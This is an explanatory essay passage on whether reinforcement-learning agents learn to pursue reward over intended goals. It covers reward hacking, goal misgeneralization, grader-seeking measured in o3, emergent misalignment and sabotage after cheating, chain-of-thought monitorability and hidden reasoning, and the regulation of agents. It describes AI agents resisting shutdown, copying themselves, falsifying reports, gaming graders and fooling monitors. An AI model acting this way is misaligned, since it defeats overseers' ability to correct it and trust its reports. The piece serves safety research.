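In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the points as the reward and assumed the agent would also finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there collecting points while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats.

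This is easy to fix, for example by rewarding the boat for passing waypoints. Byrnes expects such fixes to keep working for a while and to produce better and better products. He thinks they will fail once agents plan well enough in the real world to anticipate them. An agent can't achieve most goals if someone switches it off or changes its reward, so a capable planner would treat its programmers as an obstacle. It might hide what it was doing or copy itself to another computer.

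Byrnes points out that no step of a standard RL algorithm uses the programmers' intentions. A clever agent would presumably understand those intentions, but that wouldn't make it share them. Replacing the reward formula with a learned judge doesn't clearly help. When researchers search for the image that a trained classifier scores highest, they tend to get bizarre patterns. Byrnes also imagines paying a resourceful person to spend years getting high marks from a language-model judge, and expects that person to become an expert at fooling it.

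The boat example is good evidence that optimizing a flawed score can go badly wrong. It is much weaker evidence that agents will resist correction, because an agent can resist only if it knows about its programmers and has aims beyond the game. Byrnes answers that researchers are trying to build such agents, since nobody founds a company or lands on the moon without long-term goals. This answer applies to Silver and Sutton, who want agents that pursue goals for months or years.

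Byrnes calls the prospect terrifying but not certainly fatal. He argues that the human brain also chooses actions by RL and search, and many people are kind, so some reward function must be able to produce kindness. He has spent years looking for it and says nobody has found it yet.

### When the agent learns the wrong goal

A system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour in training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

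A further problem is that agents that plan must judge a plan before any reward arrives, using a value function trained only on rewards they have already received. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel and loses 1,000 points if it disables its speed limiter. If it has never disabled the limiter, its value function has not been trained on that penalty. A plan to disable the limiter and deliver ten more parcels may look ten points better than leaving the limiter on.

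The penalty would correct the value function afterwards, and the robot would probably not do it again. Byrnes is concerned about plans for which that correction would come too late, such as a plan to rewrite the reward function itself.

He thinks people already behave this way. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may refuse it even though it would be very rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, in effect editing their own reward function to suit their values. We usually admire this in people, but the possibility of an AI doing the same should worry programmers who hope to steer it through its reward.

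### What imitation does differently

Pretraining on people's polite replies directly makes a model more likely to write polite replies itself, but an RL agent that watches people mainly learns facts. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream. It has no reason to queue unless it already has a use for ice cream, and even then it has no reason not to push in if that works better.

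People also choose whom to imitate, and are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which nobody knows how to write into a reward function. Pretraining avoids the problem by keeping a model's behaviour near the human range. This protection is limited because that range includes lying and cruelty, but a model within it is much easier to predict than the highest-scoring result of an unrestricted search.

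Byrnes accepts that a current language model seeming nice is some evidence that it is nice. He would give the same evidence almost no weight for a powerful agent trained by RL from scratch, because seeming nice is useful for nearly any aim. The danger therefore depends on whether RL remains a training stage that modifies a model's human-like tendencies, or whether such models are replaced by systems that learn only from their own experience and would never have had those tendencies.

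### Letting users adjust the reward

To keep agents safe, Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback set how much each measured signal counts towards the reward. For example, a fitness assistant's reward could change when its user complains of sore knees. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, but they expect people to correct a bad reward gradually, by trial and error, before it does much damage.

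Their description is brief, and Byrnes reads it as a small RL system inside the reward function of a larger one. The small system might set the weights on 100 signals, such as a user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of likes on a post. Byrnes objects that every combination of weights would be dangerous if a powerful agent maximized it, so choosing among them better doesn't help. A fitness agent could get the best readings by tampering with the tracker or forcing the user to exercise. Changing the weights on heart rate, sleep and steps would only change which readings it faked or which exercises it imposed.

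A system can also aim for the feedback itself. An agent could get a supervisor to press an "approve" button by being helpful or, as Byrnes notes, by kidnapping the supervisor's children.

This criticism is right about very capable agents, and Silver and Sutton predict superhuman ones. Their plan is reasonable for weaker agents, as long as users notice the harm and can still complain, as they can with a fitness app. A shorter-term reward would also make an agent safer, since an agent rewarded for the next hour's results has little to gain from a long scheme. But it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers have studied this trade-off, and that they regard effective strategies people can't understand as a hazard, whereas Silver and Sutton present them as a benefit.

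### Whether human-like values would survive

A common reply to Byrnes is that RL doesn't produce agents that maximize reward. In GRPO, for instance, the model may never represent the reward, and training might leave it with a collection of habits that happened to score well. Byrnes agrees that RL is imperfect but thinks this misses the point, because an AI that aimed to make paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that aimed to make only paperclips, unless its aims also included people's welfare.

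RL with an ordinary reward has no obvious way to produce that concern from a random start. A pretrained model may already have it, so the reply is much stronger for language models. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewards constrain a model's motives much less than its actions. A model could get the same reward for writing correct code whether it wanted to help the user, please a grader or gain influence. Developers might therefore preserve good motives even when some rewards are flawed.

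*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly argues that a model's state before RL shapes the outcome, because behaviours that are common at the start can gain a growing advantage. But if cheating is rewarded slightly but consistently more often than honest work, it can overcome a good start. In an invented example, honest work earns the reward in 50% of attempts and cheating in 60%, and each round of training scales the frequency of each approach in proportion to its success rate. The ratio of cheating to honest work then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. If cheating begins at 1% of attempts, it overtakes honest work after about 25 rounds. If it begins at one attempt in a million, it takes about 76 rounds, so making cheating 10,000 times rarer at the start only triples the time it takes to overtake honest work.

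The example leaves out luck. At the lower rate, a run of 100,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of containing any cheats, and RL can't reinforce something the model never does. With a better grader that caught a quarter of the cheats, cheating would succeed only 45% of the time and would become rarer with every round.

So far, pretraining followed by RL seems to have worked fairly well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Developers have used much more RL in the year since then. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is less positive, reporting that current AIs routinely write answers to fit the tests, train on test data or play down problems to get a better score, though these tendencies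 are still somewhat incoherent.

### Adjusting the training

Developers can also train directly for good character. OpenAI added a small amount of RL on realistic conversations to its usual post-training, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. OpenAI reports that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. These results suggest that training good behaviour on some tasks can also improve behaviour on others.

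A better reward can also help. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Two simple rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and made half the targets harmless so that false alarms would be penalised. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality and avoided false alarms 99.6% of the time. The much larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality.

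These successes show that some bad rewards can be repaired. But Byrnes expects repairs to work until an agent is capable enough to plan around them, so these results wouldn't surprise him. Before that point, his view and a more optimistic one predict much the same results. Measuring why models behave well would provide more useful evidence.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

When the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward) rewards what developers intend, a model trying to do what they intend acts the same as one trying to score well. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

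They did this by fine-tuning the model on invented articles, papers and textbooks, because a model may distrust a claim that appears only in its prompt. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing Python code) while another authority prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

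grader gap = C(grader prefers comprehensions) − C(grader prefers loops),

where C is the percentage of answers that use comprehensions instead of loops, and the other authority always has the opposite preference. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap.

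The researchers tested checkpoints from different stages of a capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Besides the grader, the authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a made-up European law. The grader gap tended to be larger in later checkpoints. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between those two stayed small, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

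The effect extended beyond coding style to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Whether the model believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task at all costs had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

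The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. The gap was 86 points for a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly. The method also generally identified the right authority when the team had trained models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership.

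This is the most direct evidence that RL can shift a language model's aims in the direction Byrnes predicts. But it comes from one run of an older model, and OpenAI gives released models safety training. The effect may also depend on how developers do the RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that RL automatically causes the change.

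Models from both companies have shown other signs of attention to grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. METR concluded in August 2026 that a group of OpenAI's agents were mainly interested in learning how an evaluation scored them. A model could still think about its grader and do what the user wanted.

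### Why more varied training might matter

If an agent practises in only a few environments, it can learn a separate trick for each. Suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 attempts. With ten environments, the agent gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a trick for each. With 5,000, it gets two attempts at each, too few to learn much that is specific to any of them. Either way, all 10,000 attempts give it practice at general habits, such as working out what the grader rewards.

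*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. When initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is roughly a straight line. This means that each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety it needs to win is multiplied by a roughly constant factor.

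Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on a range of RL set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

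That prediction is awkward for developers. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding new environments improved agents most, so companies have a commercial reason to make training more varied. But variety also favours useful general skills. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Whether training favours reward-seeking depends on how often it scores higher than honest, competent work, and therefore on how good the graders are.

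### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that reward hacking on programming tasks can lead to broader misalignment. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through either invented documents or its prompt. They then trained it by RL in programming environments from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating was possible.

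The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had rewarded it for any of this. When the researchers had it work on the code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

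Several remedies worked, including more varied safety training. The most surprising was telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that human writing links cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like the sort of person who cheats. Instructions that permit cheating would weaken that link.

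This complicates the idea that starting from a pretrained model protects human values. The model's human-like associations seem to have caused one bad habit to lead to many others. They also made the fix possible, since a change of wording would have no effect on an agent that had never learned from text.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that, if flawed rewards are going to produce some bad motive, developers could try to make it a fairly harmless form of reward-seeking. The aim is to reduce the risk of a worse motive, such as a long-term desire for power. Developers would need to tell similar motives apart to do this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that training could plausibly produce several aims besides wanting a high reward on the current task, and that their risks differ.

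### What the spread in cheating rates means

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

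The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. RL is now a standard part of training at the leading laboratories, yet GPT-6.2 Astra has a low rate, so strong RL doesn't inevitably make a capable model cheat often. The two Google models differ almost eightfold, which suggests that a single company can change the rate a great deal, though the comparison doesn't show how because the models differ in size, age and training.

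Even an agent that cheats on only 0.8% of tasks has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks, and at 4.1% the chance is about 98%. Tests that give an agent an opportunity to cheat probably produce higher rates than ordinary work does, but testers can count only the cheating they detect. The US standards agency NIST gives this caution about its own figures on cheating in agent evaluations, which came from an automated review of transcripts that people then checked.

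A model may also have a low cheating rate either because it aims to do the task properly or because it expects graders to punish cheating. The o3 experiment shows why the difference matters. A model of the second kind would do equally well on Gray Swan's scenarios but might cheat when it thought nobody was checking. If training had merely taught models to recognize tests, the spread would overstate developers' progress.

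The spread is therefore good evidence that developers can reduce ordinary cheating in language models, but weak evidence about the agents that worry Byrnes, which would start without human text and plan much further ahead. Running the contrastive test on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would help explain the language model results. If Astra's grader gap were also much smaller than Flash's, its low cheating rate would probably reflect a real difference in aims. If the gap were just as large, Astra might only be better at working out what its graders reward.

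## Whether people could still read and test such systems

One way to learn whether a model wants to do a task properly or only to satisfy its grader is to read what it writes before it answers. Reasoning models make this partly possible because they do much of their thinking in text. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls this an accidental safety benefit, since both people and weaker, more trusted models can look through the text for signs of trouble. OpenAI has caught misbehaviour in a model during training this way, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

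### Why models think in English

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that he expects models' written chains of thought to stay useful. In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to an earlier layer only through the tokens the model writes. Shah uses the term "opaque serial depth" for the number of consecutive steps a model can take without writing anything. A model with 100 layers that performs one step per layer must write at least 100 tokens to complete a calculation of 10,000 consecutive steps. It therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory on hard problems.

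The model could still write its reasoning in a private code. Shah thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because pretraining teaches models to reason in the language people use, and RL is too inefficient to build a new language from nothing. His median guess is that reading chains of thought will remain useful for four or five years.

Byrnes infers that imitation still dominates from the fact that most chains of thought are still readable. RL usually rewards only the answer, so nothing in it keeps the reasoning readable, and a model shaped mainly by RL should drift towards gibberish. Shah argues in the other direction, inferring readability from imitation, so the two arguments are consistent but don't count as independent evidence for each other. Developers also work to keep the text readable, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned R1 on readable examples, which makes readability a less reliable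 sign of how much RL has changed a model.

### When hidden reasoning would pay

Shah's argument relies on transformers remaining the most efficient design. In pretraining, the whole text is available in advance, so chips can process all its tokens at once. A recurrent design, which passes its internal numbers from one token to the next, would lose much of that speed. In RL, the model has to write each token before starting the next anyway, so recurrence slows training less. Recurrence could also help the model, because thousands of internal numbers can carry far more information than one token.

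Suppose a recurrent design triples the cost of pretraining but halves the RL needed for the same result. If pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 5, switching raises the total from 105 to 302.5. If RL costs 1,000, switching lowers the total from 1,100 to 800. With these invented numbers, the two designs cost the same when RL costs four times as much as pretraining. A developer might also pretrain an ordinary transformer and add recurrence only for RL, which would make hidden reasoning economical at a lower level of RL spending.

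Companies' incentive to abandon readable reasoning depends on RL's share of the cost, not its share of the ability. That incentive could grow even if Byrnes is right that imitation supplies most of what models can do.

Hidden reasoning has not easily improved results so far, though. Shah points to Coconut, a method that feeds a model's internal numbers back into it instead of a word. He says later researchers got better results by feeding back only the model's probabilities for the next token, presumably because models are best at the kind of reasoning they learned from people. Those probabilities are still fairly readable. Researchers can also delete all but the two most likely tokens at each step and see whether the model behaves the same. If it does, the deleted tokens probably weren't carrying a second, hidden line of reasoning.

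In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", which runs information through some layers more than once before the model writes a token. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny using recurrence but said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example above, doubling the depth would cut the minimum number of written tokens from 100 to 50, so the model would still have to write down a good deal.

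Pachocki's figure is reassuring about Astra but gives little information about its successors. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which asked developers to report changes like this one. The paper, which had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity".

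### Readable text can still mislead

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model that is asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The model writes that the product is 6, that the sum of 2 and 3 is 23, and that 6 is greater than 5, so the answer is yes. The answer is right, but the model must have corrected the 23 in a step it didn't write down. Another model might answer yes to every question about primes and then write a sensible justification each time.

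*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise presents evidence from individual steps that written reasoning is an imperfect means of oversight. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak replies that researchers exaggerate the problem by testing tasks a model can do without writing anything. He cites work by METR and Google DeepMind in which the text matched the model's real reasoning more closely as tasks got harder. This is encouraging, since the most dangerous plans would presumably be hard to make. But a model could work out a complicated plan in plain English and still omit something important, such as its reason for carrying it out.

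These systems can also produce more reasoning text than people can practically read. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research describes a security test in which one attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning. The model became fixated on two real people unconnected to the test and spent the rest of the attempt trying to attack them through their software. Reading all the reasoning at 250 words a minute would take a person about two and a half working years. Developers therefore must rely on other models to read or summarize such text, and those models can make mistakes.

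### What RL does to chains of thought

RL can make a model's reasoning harder to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more readable, so this loss of legibility isn't inevitable.

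Schoen, who has read many of OpenAI's chains of thought, noticed that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more common during training. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports Schoen's estimate that models use these words in roughly their English sense only about a third of the time. In the other cases, the meaning is unclear.

These words may be meaningless rather than a secret language. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and attributes it to drift, because repeating a word is inefficient. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests this could happen because RL can reinforce useless words that happened to appear in successful attempts, just as GRPO reinforces pointless detours. Even if the words are meaningless, they make it harder to find the parts of the reasoning that have meaning.

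OpenAI has measured how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The score in *Monitoring Monitorability* is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a summary of its study, OpenAI says that monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and answers. The study found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially reduce monitorability. It scored monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they caught by the share of good cases they correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good cases.

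In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which would make it hard for them to hide a plan. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that RL and training on model-written data can increase that control. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also let models do more without writing anything. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. These results don't contradict the earlier study, because a model that can control its reasoning text won't necessarily use that control to deceive, but they suggest that the study's encouraging findings may not hold for later models.

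The choice of reward also affects how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that RL with checkable rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it, while *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that flawed rewards make it harder. Even rewarding short reasoning doesn't always harm monitorability, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026).

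*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes a subtler failure, in which RL-trained models write plausible excuses for breaking their instructions that fool the models monitoring them. The paper cites earlier work in which penalizing suspicious reasoning merely taught models to hide it. Developers who want an honest view of a model's reasoning may therefore have to leave the reasoning text out of the reward and accept some drift.

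### What other designs expose

Replacing language models wouldn't necessarily make AI unreadable. An explicit planner exposes things that a chain of thought doesn't.

| Design | What people can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | its written reasoning | the computation behind each token |
| AlphaZero | every position in its search, with a value for each | why the network gave it that value |
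| V-JEPA 2 | the goal image, the candidate actions and their scores | most of the content of the predicted states |
| Dreamer 4 | video of what it expects to happen | why the policy chooses an action |
| Game program written by a coding agent | all the code | how the agent's model came up with it |
| Agent with its own learned internal code | its actions and rewards | nearly all its reasoning |

*Limits to Legibility* notes that AlphaGo's tree search is naturally readable, because its argument for a move is a sequence of board positions. That argument ends with an evaluation from the neural network, which can't be read in the same way. MuZero is harder to follow, since the positions it searches through needn't look like a board.

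LeCun's kind of planner has an advantage because people choose the goal and can see the planned actions before the machine moves. With V-JEPA 2, they could reject a plan that would swing a robot arm towards a person. But each predicted state is a very long list of numbers, so they would need a reliable way to identify the person in it. A business planner would be even harder to check, because individually harmless actions might cause harm in combination.

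An agent that learned only from experience would be the hardest to read. It would have no reason to think in English, and Silver and Sutton expect agents to find better ways of thinking than human language. Researchers could try to decode its internal activity, but without the words that help them interpret language models.

### Testing something that keeps learning

Testers who examine a system before release assume that people will use the same system. That is roughly true of a language model with fixed weights. If it passes all of 300 independent tests, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on similar tasks is below 1%. If its weights then change, that estimate no longer applies to the new version.

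Shah argues that capabilities change fairly smoothly from one model to the next, but that small differences in training can greatly change a model's tendency to misbehave. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah thinks people overemphasize testing before release, but he would still check for this tendency before every launch. Each update to one of Sutton's agents would be a small launch, so if 10,000 users each had an agent that learned overnight, there would be 10,000 new versions to check every morning.

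A company could collect updates into batches, test each batch, and keep old versions to go back to, but it would lose some of the quick, personal learning that Sutton and Javed want. The company could also monitor agents in use, but learning after release makes that harder too. A language model that works for weeks usually keeps its notes as text. An agent that remembers by changing its weights could develop a plan over many days without writing it down, even if it reasoned in clear English each day.

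### Agents that nobody can safely test

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that testing fails for some systems even if they never change. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer plans it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. The definition includes RL agents with long horizons and systems that imitate such agents, but not systems that only imitate people.

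An agent that tries to maximize its reward has an incentive to stop people from ever withholding it. To find out whether a very capable agent would do so, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might succeed. If they give it a fake opportunity, it may recognize the test and behave well, which would make the result uninformative. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

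Shah's main reason for optimism also raises doubts about how many systems the proposal would cover. He expects developers to run RL on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, not a year, so a model would most naturally learn to cheat within that time. Such a model would have much less reason to seize power. He accepts that short-term deception could generalize into longer-term aims but doesn't think this is the most likely result. His argument is reasonable for language models, but it doesn't work well for Silver and Sutton's agents because they are meant to pursue goals for months or years.

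Testers can also partly avoid the dilemma. They can study weaker versions, look inside a model, or change its beliefs about who is grading it, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. None of these methods requires giving a dangerous agent a real chance to escape, though each might fail on a much more capable agent. The most practical difficulty is deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable" without testing them. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to rely partly on the resources used to build a system, so their proposal depends on how well those resources predict danger.

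### How the law counts RL

Existing laws use training compute this way. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and was amended to follow California's law closely.

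Moving compute from pretraining to RL doesn't take it out of the total. SB 53 explicitly includes later fine-tuning and RL, and the EU Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. It is still unclear, for example, whether SB 53 counts the compute used to write attempts that the developer then throws away. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6. If a model with 100 billion weights writes 10 trillion tokens and trains on a quarter of them, the writing takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations and the training takes 1.5 × 10²⁴, so leaving out the writing would omit more than half of these operations.

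RL poses a bigger problem because it can make a model much more capable without adding much compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of reasoning training replaced $180 million of pretraining. If $200 million bought 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the cheaper model would need only about 2.2 × 10²⁵. It would be just as capable, but it would exceed only the European threshold and not the American ones.

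Companies that improve someone else's model could also fall outside the rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1 with about 5% of the chip-hours that V3 took, so another company could have done the same and stayed far below the threshold.

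Replacements for language models might not fit the legal definitions. SB 53 covers models trained on "a broad data set", and it isn't clear that this includes an agent that starts with no data and generates its own experience. Under the European Commission's usual test, a general-purpose model must be able to generate language, images or video, which a pure planner might not do. Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product, would also be exempt from California's duty to publish a safety framework, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI could train on a single gaming card, compute thresholds would not catch it. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, such a card would take about 32,000 years to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

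The EU can partly make up for this, because the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. But none of the three thresholds measures whether people can follow a system's reasoning. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI companies shouldn't make systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinise. A rule based on this principle could limit opaque serial depth, which engineers can calculate from a model's design before they train it. Shah favours making such a limit an industry standard, so that no company has to give up an advantage alone.
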